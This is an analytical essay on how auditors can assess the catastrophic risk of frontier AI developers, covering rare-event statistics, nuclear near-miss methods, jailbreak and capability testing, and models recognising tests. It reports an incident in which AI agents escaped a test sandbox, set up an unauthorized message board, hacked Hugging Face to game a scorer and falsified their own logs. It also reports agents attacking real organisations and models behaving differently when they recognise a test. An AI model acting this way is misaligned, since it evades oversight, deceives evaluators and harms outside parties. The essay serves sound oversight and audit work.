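The code of practice has in effect narrowed the AI Act's notion further. It names four risks that every signatory with a covered model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. In an earlier draft of their paper, Hacker and colleagues wrote that the large US technology companies and the "existential risk lobby" had pressed for this emphasis on extreme risks during the negotiations. They conceded that the other side had a valid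 argument, because algorithmic discrimination is much older than general-purpose models and so is hard to call specific to the most advanced ones.

Their criticism is convincing for continuous harms to users, where the damage depends largely on how many people are exposed, but weaker for rare large-scale events. A threshold of 45 million users would never bring an unreleased model under scrutiny, while a threshold based on capability might. For weapons, it is also close to right to ask how much more a new model can do than an old one.

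The two kinds of harm also need different evidence. An auditor can estimate a diffuse harm from past data, and an error in one month's figures does little damage. To assess the risk of a single disaster, the auditor has to judge what the model could do if someone used it maliciously and whether the safeguards would hold, and one error may be enough to let the disaster happen. Hacker and colleagues' argument is about which risks the law should recognize, so a legislator could adopt their broad notion of systemic risk and still prescribe separate methods for assessing each kind of harm.

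A more awkward objection to the split comes from *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Most discussion of existential risk concerns a "decisive" event, but the paper describes an "accumulative" path, in which different AI harms interact and weaken a society's systems until they fail. If that is right, an auditor who files manipulation and fraud under everyday harms could miss how a catastrophe builds up. But the paper acknowledges that such interactions are harder to model mathematically than a single event. An auditor would also have trouble attributing them to any one company.

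### One audit or two

Brundage and colleagues would put everyday and catastrophic harms into one audit. They propose four categories of risk:

- intentional misuse, from fraud to weapons;
- unintended behavior, including loss of control;
- information security, such as the theft of a model;
- "emergent social phenomena", such as emotional dependence on AI and the facilitation of self-harm.

They leave out changes that no single company causes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. They tested the list against the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI. The categories covered every case except those that did not involve frontier AI and those that did little harm. This is a fair test for harms that have already happened, but it cannot show whether the list covers an unprecedented disaster.

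The state laws have a different scope. According to Brundage and colleagues, the California and New York laws fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behavior, and omit the social phenomena. The EU code fully covers the first three and partly covers the social phenomena. Brundage and colleagues accept that someone could endorse their approach to auditing and still prefer a different scope.

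The main reason given for auditing the company as a whole is that its parts interact. The same security team may protect both users' conversations and the model itself, and managers who cut corners on one may cut them on the other. Two separate auditors could each miss these connections. But everyday harms produce far more data and complaints, and could take up most of an auditor's time. A single verdict also would not show which risk it was about, much as one failed duty makes a whole DSA opinion negative.

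The four categories do not solve this, because they group harms by cause. Misuse alone includes synthetic intimate images, which an auditor can often sample; fraud, which an auditor sees only in part; and biological weapons, where there may be no cases at all. One team could examine all of them, but it would need separate evidence and conclusions for each. If the team found that OpenAI handled conversations about self-harm well, it would learn something useful about the company's monitoring staff but very little about whether a trained biologist could get past the safeguards on pathogens.

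## What a clean record shows about a rare disaster

An auditor can estimate how often a platform's moderators make mistakes by checking a random sample of their decisions. Suppose the auditor checks 10,000 decisions and finds 200 errors, a rate of 2%. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 10,000), or about 0.27 percentage points. The true rate therefore probably lies between 1.73% and 2.27%, and the auditor can narrow that range by checking more decisions.

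Suppose a frontier developer's models have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe. The developer has only one history, and so far it contains no catastrophes. The formula above is useless here because an observed rate of zero gives a margin of error of zero, as if the auditor had proved there was no risk.

### The rule of three

If the risk is p in every year, and one year has no bearing on the next, the chance of n years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the more surprising a long clean run becomes. By convention, statisticians reject a value of p if it would have given the observed result less than a 5% chance. The highest value that still fits the record therefore solves

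(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if something has not happened in n trials, its chance per trial is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication. After 300 operations without one, a surgeon can rule out a rate above 1 in 100, but not a rate of 1 in 200.

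The developer would need about 3,000 clean years to bring the limit down to 1 in 1,000 a year, and ChatGPT is four years old.

Five clean years are weak evidence that the risk is low. The shortcut is inaccurate for so few trials, but the full equation gives an upper limit of 45%, so the record rules out only yearly risks above that. The limit is not an estimate of the risk, since a developer whose models posed no risk would have the same record.

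Counting each conversation as a trial, instead of each year, gives the same result, even for a popular model that handles billions of conversations. If the model handles N conversations a year, five clean years limit the chance of a disaster per conversation to 3/(5N), which is tiny. Over the next year's N conversations, that limit allows at most 0.6 expected disasters, or up to a 45% chance of at least one, as before. If use doubles, the limit rises to 70%. Conversations are also not alike, since nearly all of them concern homework, code and recipes, and the record may contain hardly any from a skilled person trying to make a weapon.

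### Starting from a belief about the risk

The rule of three uses only the record and leaves out everything else an auditor knows. Bayesian statistics includes that other knowledge by treating a probability as a degree of belief, which the auditor revises as evidence arrives.

Suppose the auditor considers only two possibilities. Either the developer's precautions are poor and the yearly risk is 10%, or they are good and the risk is 0.1%. Before looking at the record, the auditor thinks these equally likely. Five clean years have a 59% chance of happening if the risk is 10% (0.9 to the power of 5) and a 99.5% chance if it is 0.1%. Because the starting odds are equal, the probability left on the higher figure is

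0.59 ÷ (0.59 + 0.995) ≈ 0.37

Suppose an auditor starts by thinking it equally likely that the annual risk of a disaster is 10% or 0.1%. After five years without a disaster, the auditor should still put a 37% chance on the higher figure. The average of the two figures, weighted by their probabilities, has fallen only from about 5% a year to 3.8%. Ten clean years would leave a 26% chance on the higher figure, and thirty would leave 4%. If the choice were instead between 1% and 0.1%, even thirty clean years would leave a 43% chance on the higher figure.

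The starting belief matters more than the record. An auditor who began with a 10% chance of poor precautions would end with 6% after five clean years, and one who began with 90% would end with 84%. No neutral starting belief settles the matter. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that different starting beliefs designed to express ignorance can lead to conflicting advice when the event has never happened. It also warns that cautious 95% limits can mislead when used in later calculations, and recommends stating all the available information openly instead. This seems right for auditors too, since anyone who entered the 45% limit into a cost-benefit calculation as though it were the risk would get an absurd answer.

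The auditor would learn far more from a catastrophe than from a clean year. A clean year lowers the odds that the 10% figure is right by about a tenth, while a catastrophe would raise them a hundredfold. If one happened in the sixth year, the auditor's confidence that the precautions had been poor would rise from 37% to 98%.

### Why the real record is weaker still

Both calculations assume that the risk is the same every year. But developers replace their leading models within months, so a five-year record covers several different systems. If the early models lacked the knowledge to help someone make a weapon, the years of their use are no evidence about the risk from a model that has that knowledge.

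*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) examines how far a self-driving car's clean record carries over after a change. In its worked example, a car that has driven safely in winter must now drive in summer. The example assumes 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, since difficult conditions make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. On these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones, and adding more winter driving soon stops helping.

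That case is favorable because the car did not change. The method does not yet cover changes to the system, such as new software, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave for future work. A developer could argue that a new model has better safeguards than the old one, but it would struggle to justify 90% confidence that the new model is no more dangerous when the main reason for releasing it is that it can do more.

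The years are not independent trials either, because people trying to misuse a model learn from earlier attempts. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of phishing, where the failure of an attacker's first 100 attempts informs the 101st. A risk calculation that treats the attempts as independent will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds. Similarly, once somebody finds a way around a model's refusals and posts it online, a safeguard that held for four years may fail for everyone within a week.

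The record may also be less clean than it looks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that it is hard to tell how much AI and people each contributed to an incident. Databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record AI's part in an attack, even when other sources confirm it. People would notice a billion-dollar cyberattack but might never learn that a model contributed to it.

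Ten developers with five clean years each have fifty company-years between them. If their failures are unrelated, pooling their records lowers the limit from 45% to about 6%. But developers train on overlapping data, use similar methods to make models refuse dangerous requests, and may all rely on the same tests. If all ten share one flaw, the fifty company-years provide little more evidence than five.

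Software engineering provides evidence that people working separately make the same mistakes. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of the same program on a million inputs each. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been unrelated. Part of the reason, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), is that some inputs are harder than others, so even teams that work apart tend to fail on the same ones.

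### What engineers learned about very reliable software

Both 1993 papers are about how anyone could show that software for an aircraft or a reactor almost never fails. The most quoted target for airliners was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. This target is less extreme than it sounds, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure.

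Littlewood and Strigini work out what an observer with no other information can conclude from a period without failure. If software has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000. An even chance of a billion more would require a billion clean hours already, or about 114,000 years. For a developer with five clean years, the formula gives an even chance of a catastrophe within the next five. This is a pessimistic estimate that assumes ignorance, and an auditor who knew anything reassuring about the company could reasonably estimate a lower risk.

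Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long it would take for testing to reveal a rare failure. If the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, the first failure should take about 1.14 million years of testing to appear, or 114 years with 10,000 copies tested at once. They also show how a long test without failures can mislead. Suppose engineers have several versions of a program, each failing once in 100,000 hours, and assume that the versions fail independently. They would then put the chance of two failing at once at about one in ten billion per hour. If a shared error made the real figure a thousand times higher, a hundred years of testing would most likely still not reveal the error.

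Fixing each fault as it appears does not solve the problem, because the common faults are found and removed first and the rare ones remain. In one study that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults in some large systems each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault. Similarly, patching every known way around a model's refusals improves the model, but nobody can tell how many rare failures remain.

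Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept a less demanding requirement or give up measuring whether software meets it. Littlewood and Strigini discuss what else could justify confidence, and several of their suggestions might help with frontier AI:

- **Experience with similar products.** This helps less than one might hope. If a design method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who started with no opinion should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which after six successes is 7/8. Here "success" means that the product really is as reliable as required, and nobody can confirm that for a frontier model.
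- **Small steps.** Each new design changes as little as possible from one that people already trust. This conflicts with how developers compete, though they could still release a model gradually.
- **A simple, separate safety system.** Engineers can analyze a small mechanism that shuts down a reactor more easily than the software that runs it. The same idea appears in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), which proposes pairing a car's machine-learning system with a conventional one that engineers can verify. A conventional program could cut off an AI agent's network access, but it is much harder to write one that recognizes dangerous biology.
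- **Mathematical proof.** A proof covers a formal description of the system, which may not match the system or its surroundings.

Combining such evidence raises confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini thought the gain would not be dramatic. They advised avoiding the need for extremely reliable software. They cite a British nuclear industry guideline under which safety assessments could never assume that critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands, so other protections had to provide any further reduction in risk.

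Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, judged that their basic message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but doubt had shifted to whether the test equipment was reliable and identified failures correctly. AI developers face this problem too, since they can run millions of automated attempts to extract dangerous help without knowing how closely these resemble a real attacker's. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone could show, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

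In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), Littlewood and Strigini gave more weight than before to the possibility that a program contains no relevant fault at all. A fault-free program never fails, however long it runs, so 90% confidence that a program is fault-free gives at least a 90% chance that it will never fail. The nearest equivalent in AI is a model that lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but the argument that a model lacks this knowledge becomes weaker as models improve.

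### Nuclear power, aviation and insurance

Nuclear regulators, aviation authorities and insurers can routinely deal with rare disasters because they seldom estimate a disaster's likelihood from how often it has happened.

Nuclear engineers divide the disaster into smaller events that they can measure. Jackson and colleagues trace the method to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which used event trees (what could follow from a first failure) and fault trees (which combinations of failures could cause a given outcome). If a reactor has a dangerous emergency once in 100 years and its shutdown system fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed, an uncontrolled accident should happen about once in a million years, provided that whatever causes the emergency does not also disable the shutdown system. Engineers can test the shutdown system's failure rate without waiting for an accident. By the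 rule of three, 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure would support the figure.

Pumps and valves also fail often enough to give the regulators statistics, and physical laws govern how a reactor heats up when it loses coolant. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes how regulators also require a plant to survive a fixed list of severe accidents, whatever their probability, such as a major break in a coolant pipe combined with the worst single failure of a safety system. But this kind of analysis had struggled to predict the cascade of equipment failures and human errors involved in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

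Aviation uses a similar mixture. Manufacturers must demonstrate that an aircraft can climb safely after losing an engine at the worst moment of takeoff, and large fleets then build up millions of flying hours with the same design. But the guidance that Littlewood and Strigini examined set no numerical requirement for the software on board, because no available method could establish one with enough confidence. It prescribed good practice instead, which they considered insufficient. The aviation precedent is therefore strong for engines but weak for software, the part of an aircraft that most resembles an AI model.

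Insurers also don't have to rely on past losses alone. When losses are rare, they can build a causal model, for instance by simulating many hurricanes and estimating the damage to the buildings in their path. They can also absorb a mistake about one customer if the premiums from the others cover the loss. An auditor who has to reach a conclusion about a single developer cannot offset a mistake this way.

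Private insurance also has limits with extreme events, and governments have had to support cover for nuclear accidents and terrorism. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that private insurers could just about absorb AI catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. Larger ones, such as an attack with a biological weapon or the collapse of critical infrastructure, would be nearly uninsurable. Criminal misuse is hard to price at any size. Trout (2025), who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, is more hopeful in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers could make frontier AI safer, but thinks this would take a carefully designed legal mandate and probably a specialized insurer.

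Frontier AI has little of what makes these methods work. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* notes that engineers cannot test a model's parts separately, as they can test a pump. They also have no theory that predicts a model's behavior as physics predicts a reactor's. Because a general-purpose model can do so many things, nobody can draw up a complete and stable list of accidents it must survive. Historical data are also thin. *Dark Speculation* (2025) observes that drug regulators can count cases of liver damage because laboratory tests identify it and patient records accumulate. For frontier AI, some of the most important harms may not have been imagined yet.

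The nuclear method of dividing a disaster into steps can still be useful. One proposal multiplies the chance that a model has a dangerous capability, the chance that someone misuses it, and the chance that harm follows. This helps identify the step where a safeguard would do the most good. But the numbers are much less certain than those for a reactor, because people who misuse a model, unlike pumps that fail, look for the weakest point.

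Jackson and colleagues review the data that could fill the gaps and find problems with each kind. Test scores indicate whether an AI model has a capability, but not how likely anyone is to use it. Reports of past incidents are patchy and often lack detail. Expert judgment can help, but experts struggle to calibrate their estimates without prior data. Another problem is that most current risk models treat the uncertain quantities in a chain as unconnected, although five quantities form ten pairs that might be connected, and ten quantities form forty-five.

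## Evidence available before a catastrophe

Years without a disaster are weak evidence that a frontier developer is safe, but an auditor can use other evidence. Testers can measure a model's capabilities before its public release, and specialists can test the developer's safeguards and security by attacking them. There are also detailed records of several AI systems that went part of the way towards a serious accident in 2026.

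### What capability evaluations measure

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including whether it can do dangerous things. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published results from its hardest hacking test so far. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. To succeed, a model had to gain administrator control of the part of the network that held the company's research. Nobody helped the models, and the designers had not planted a weakness for them to find.

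*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs it finished. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 12 successes in a row is p^12, which is below 5% when p is under about 78%. An auditor can therefore be fairly confident that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed at least three times in four against this network under these conditions.

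The conditions were easier than reality in several ways, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team watched for intruders or responded to them.
- AISI had turned off one of Windows's own protections because it did not work well in the simulation.
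- A configuration mistake let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

Other features may have made the test harder. The simulated company had no real users to trick and none of the neglected old systems that give attackers a way into many organizations. AISI also noted that better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results. Nobody can combine these factors into a single correction, so the result doesn't show how often the models would succeed against a real company.

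A success shows that the model has the ability, since a model is very unlikely to take over a hardened network twelve times by luck. A failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because the result depends on the time, tools and budget the testers provided. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at AISI's test, yet in July agents running on it had taken part in a break-in at a real company, with help from agents running on a stronger model.

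OpenAI allowed for this problem when it assessed Astra before release. Its safety framework rates a model "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It is right for a developer to treat a threshold as crossed until tests show otherwise, and an auditor can check whether the developer then applied the safeguards its framework requires.

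A test that a model always passes cannot measure further improvement, so graded tests are more useful. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Biology is harder to test than hacking, because nobody can responsibly let a model guide a person all the way to a working pathogen. Testers have to stop at harmless substitutes, and the auditor has to judge how much the missing steps matter.

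### What it means for a safeguard to pass

Testers usually run capability evaluations with the safeguards off. They test the safeguards separately by trying to defeat them, often with "jailbreaks", which are tricks that get past the model's refusals. OpenAI reports that in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is a large improvement, but 8.5% of the requests still get through. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from earlier attempts, so the average over a fixed set of requests is a poor guide to what a patient attacker could achieve.

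The choice of attacks also limits what a test can show. OpenAI checks new models against jailbreaks from earlier testing, which shows that old holes remain closed. It also runs new automated attacks, but these find only what the company's own attacking software can discover. If six specialists each spend forty hours on a model's safeguards and find no way through, the auditor learns that similar people would probably need more than a week to find one. A criminal group with six months, and perhaps another AI model to help it, could still succeed. A single successful attack shows that a safeguard has a hole, but a pass is informative only if the auditor also knows who attacked, for how long and with what access.

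Some safeguards also depend on the developer controlling access to the model. The Decoder notes that monitoring, classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) and limits on users cannot be reliably applied to models that anyone can download. The same is true if a thief copies a model's weights. Even a perfect score on refusals would then give little assurance, so the auditor also needs evidence about the developer's security.

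Organizations commonly get this evidence by asking specialists to break into their systems. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reports on two such exercises by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, in which testers gained initial access to both a water facility and a government organization. The water facility quickly detected them and shut them out, while the government organization failed to act on its security alerts. Recording only whether the testers got in would have given both organizations the same result. How staff respond to an intrusion is arguably better evidence than a list of known vulnerabilities, because a good response can also stop an attack that nobody foresaw.

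### How nuclear regulators learn from near misses

Nuclear regulators also have few disasters to study, so they examine near misses, events in which some but not all of the steps to a disaster occurred. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began a program for this in 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes how analysts place a real event on an event tree and calculate the chance that it would have gone on to damage the reactor core. They treat failures that occurred as certain and give the remaining barriers their usual chance of failing.

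Suppose a storm cuts a nuclear plant off from the electricity grid, which normally powers its cooling pumps. The core is damaged only if both backup generators fail, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam fails, and the operators do not restore power in time. If each generator fails one time in 50 and their failures are unrelated, both fail one time in 2,500. These figures are invented for illustration.

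| What happened | Both generators out | Steam-driven pump fails | Power not restored in time | Chance of core damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid lost, all equipment available | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| Grid lost, one generator already under repair | 1 in 50 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Grid lost, both generators failed | certain | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |

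Nobody is hurt in any of these cases, so a record of accidents would not distinguish them. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) generally counts an event as a precursor if the chance of core damage was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in 1,000. The storm alone would fall below the first threshold. With one generator under repair, it would be a precursor. With both generators failed, the NRC would include it in its reports to Congress.

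For the first study, covering 1969 to 1979, analysts reviewed about 19,400 event reports and found 169 precursors. From these they estimated that severe core damage would occur about once in 430 years of operating one reactor. For 1980 and 1981 the estimate was about once in 6,250 years. Sattison attributes the lower estimated frequency partly to more reliable equipment and extra protection, but warns against inferring long-term trends from the program because its methods kept changing.

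The program depends on data that few other industries have. The law requires plants to report every event in which a safety function fails or degrades, or the plant departs from its license conditions. NRC inspectors work permanently at each site, so a plant could hardly hide such an event, and penalties are severe. Analysts could also draw on the Reactor Safety Study and equipment failure statistics.

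### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models with their usual cyber safeguards reduced. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had designed the test environment to keep the models off the open internet, but AI agents (copies of the models working on their own with software tools) got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

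The main facts are well established. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had attacked the company over a weekend. OpenAI (2026) admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible. Its later timeline puts the main break-in on 11 and 12 July, a Saturday and Sunday, which matches what Hugging Face wrote before it knew who the attacker was. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

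At OpenAI's request, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the AI safety organization Redwood Research investigated the attack. They found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to the hacking test, and attacked mainly to learn how its automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had obtained by cheating (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). In July, before the investigation, OpenAI had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives cheating as a main cause, and adds that many agents had the correct answer days before they stopped attacking. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they were trying to evade.

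For an auditor, the weeks before the attack are the most interesting part:

- **Mid-May:** agents in training began leaving notes for one another in a shared software store, which became an unauthorized message board.
- **Late May:** an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in a hacking test and advised that the test did not have to stop.
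- **4 and 5 July:** the agents' activity knocked the store offline. OpenAI found that someone had taken administrator control of it, and repaired it. The leaders of the response did not grasp the significance of the message board.
- **7 July:** hacking tests resumed.
- **8 to 13 July:** agents got out again and broke into Hugging Face.
- **19 and 20 July:** a new alert led OpenAI to discover what had happened.

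The incident can be drawn as an event tree whose barriers were the isolation of the test environment, the monitoring, the staff's response to alerts, and the defenses of outside companies. By the end of May the isolation had already failed. On 27 June the monitoring worked, but the response did not stop the agents. By 12 July Hugging Face's defenses had failed too, though its staff then detected and removed the intruders. Once these barriers had failed, the incident was not much worse largely because the agents were pursuing a test score and had broken into a company that hosts datasets rather than, for example, a hospital. The kinds of conduct in the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk include an attack without meaningful human oversight and an escape from the developer's control. The incident appears to have met that part of the definition but came nowhere near the required casualties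 or damage.

The nuclear method fails at the calculation, because auditors have no data that could settle a disagreement about the probabilities. One auditor might estimate a 1 in 10 chance that agents in this position would attack a system on which lives depend, and a 1 in 100 chance that the harm would then reach the legal threshold. The combined chance is 1 in 1,000, which would count as a significant precursor on the nuclear scale. Another auditor might put each chance at 1 in 1,000 and arrive at 1 in 1 million.

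But the analysis is useful even without a final number, because it identifies which barriers failed and whether the company repaired them. An auditor who had read OpenAI's records on 28 June would have found a broken barrier and a questionable decision to continue, almost two weeks before the break-in. This example is the best answer to the claim that there is nothing to observe before a catastrophe.

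Some near misses happen often enough to count. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a hacking test. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, an agent had acted against real people and organizations on the internet. The 95% range is roughly 4% to 14%, but this is a rough guide because AISI ran the same task on several models, gave the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

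The collection of evidence itself caused these incidents, which has no real parallel in platform audits. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its work by October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that US agencies published voluntary guidance on securing test environments the same month. An auditor who demands more testing should also ask whether the developer can run the tests safely.

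Near misses are evidence mainly about the path to catastrophe where they occur, so escapes by models during hacking tests are almost no evidence about the risk from biological weapons. Fewer near misses could mean that models are behaving better or that monitoring is missing more of them.

Outsiders may also see only part of an event. Redwood Research says that its chief scientist and two METR staff worked unpaid at OpenAI's premises over six days and mostly examined the period from 7 to 13 July. The earlier incidents, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies were out of scope. The main period they examined therefore did not include the decision on 27 June to let the test continue, which is one of the things an auditor would most want to understand.

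### What developers have to report

Auditors could learn of near misses from the critical safety incident reports that the state laws require. California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, and Illinois gives 72 hours. If both rules had applied to the Hugging Face incident and discovery had counted from 20 July, a report would have been due in Illinois by 23 July and in California by 4 August. The twelve-day difference hardly matters to an auditor who arrives months later, though it does matter to a regulator who may need to act at once.

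The definition of an incident matters more. Nobody was injured in July, so only the one kind of incident that does not require harm could apply. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but excludes behavior in a test designed to provoke such deception. The Hugging Face incident began in a test, but one designed to measure hacking, so lawyers could argue either way about whether OpenAI would have had to report it. The alert of 27 June would almost certainly have gone unreported.

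Nuclear plants must report failures of safety equipment even when no harm follows, so analysts had 19,400 reports to search. An auditor relying on reports under the state laws might have few or none. The developer's own alerts, and its notes on why staff let a test continue, would be a much richer source, as long as the auditor can see them.

### When a model recognizes the test

All test results rest on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Platform auditors rarely have to worry about this, because a recommender system treats an auditor's account like any other unless somebody has programmed it to do otherwise. A language model, however, may work out from the wording of a task that it is probably being tested, and behave differently as a result.

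The evidence that models can recognize tests is fairly strong. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which frontier models distinguished records of tests from records of real use better than chance, but less well than people did. For *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a simple detector on the internal activity of six models. In all six, it scored above 0.7 at separating test prompts from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that, across 37 openly available models, the ability came mainly from training models to follow instructions, not from their size.

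It is less clear how much this recognition changes behavior. In work that *Xeno-Interpretability* describes, models that reasoned explicitly about being tested took fewer covert actions, and suppressing that reasoning could increase such actions. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which only five of 25 models complied noticeably more in one setting than in the other, and a 2026 study in which a model's remarks about being tested had little effect on what it did. The average effect may well be small, but an auditor has to assess one particular model, and five in 25 is not a negligible share.

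*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model's recognition that it is being tested can distort results in either direction. The model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences. Successes in a hacking test are the least affected, since a model cannot pretend to break into a network. Reassuring results, in which a model failed at something dangerous or declined to do it, are more doubtful. In the Hugging Face incident, agents also altered records of their own actions to fool the scorer, so test logs may need checking too.

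Developers have begun to check whether models recognise safety tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model remarks that it is being tested during safety tests and during real use. If such remarks are much more common in the tests, the tests are probably unrealistic. However, a model may recognise a test without saying so. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) used records of the institute's own staff working with an AI coding tool as a sample of real use, and suggests that some recognition may be unavoidable. Many of the risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably do not yet give to models, so a model given such a task has good reason to suspect a test.

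The closest platform equivalent to a model that behaves differently under test would be a company that shows its auditor a cleaned-up test environment, such as a copy of the video feed without the worst videos. Somebody at the company would have to decide to do this, and colleagues would probably know. The auditor could catch it by comparing the copy with logs of what users saw, or by opening accounts without telling the company. A model may behave differently under test without anyone having decided that it should, so the developer may be as misled as the auditor. The auditor's independence from the company protects against a staged environment, but not against a model that does this on its own. Comparing tests with real use still helps for everyday tasks, but the developer has no logs of its model being offered a real chance to do catastrophic harm.

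## What an auditor can conclude about the future

Test results, simulated attacks and records of near misses give an auditor plenty to work with, but the audit still has to end in a conclusion that somebody signs. An auditor of a frontier developer might sign any of these statements:

- The developer followed its safety framework.
- The framework's reasoning and evidence support the developer's claim that the risk of catastrophe is low.
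- The developer's models will not contribute to a catastrophe.

Conclusions about compliance, reasoning and outcomes need different evidence, and an auditor can be far more confident about compliance than about the other two. A company could easily blur these conclusions in a press release.

### Compliance, reasoning and outcome

Whether a developer followed its framework is a question about the past. Suppose the framework forbids release until outside specialists have spent forty hours trying, and failing, to get past a model's refusals on dangerous biology. The auditor can read the specialists' contract and time sheets, compare the date of their report with the release date, repeat some of their attacks and interview whoever approved the release. If a manager released the model two days before the specialists finished, the auditor will probably find this in the records. The auditor can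 state with reasonable assurance whether the developer followed its framework because, as in an audit of a platform's complaints system, the events have happened and left traces. Illinois will require a statement of this kind from 2028.

The auditor can check that the company ran its tests as described. But a claim of low risk also depends on judgements that no record can settle, such as whether the tests would have revealed a dangerous ability, or whether real attackers will be more skilled than the specialists were. Two competent auditors could therefore read the same file and disagree about whether the reasoning supports the claim.

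METR has already published such conclusions. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was a "very low but not negligible" risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by Claude Opus 4.6 acting against its developer's intentions. It called several steps of Anthropic's argument weak and said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use. In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. In the first version of that review, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim.

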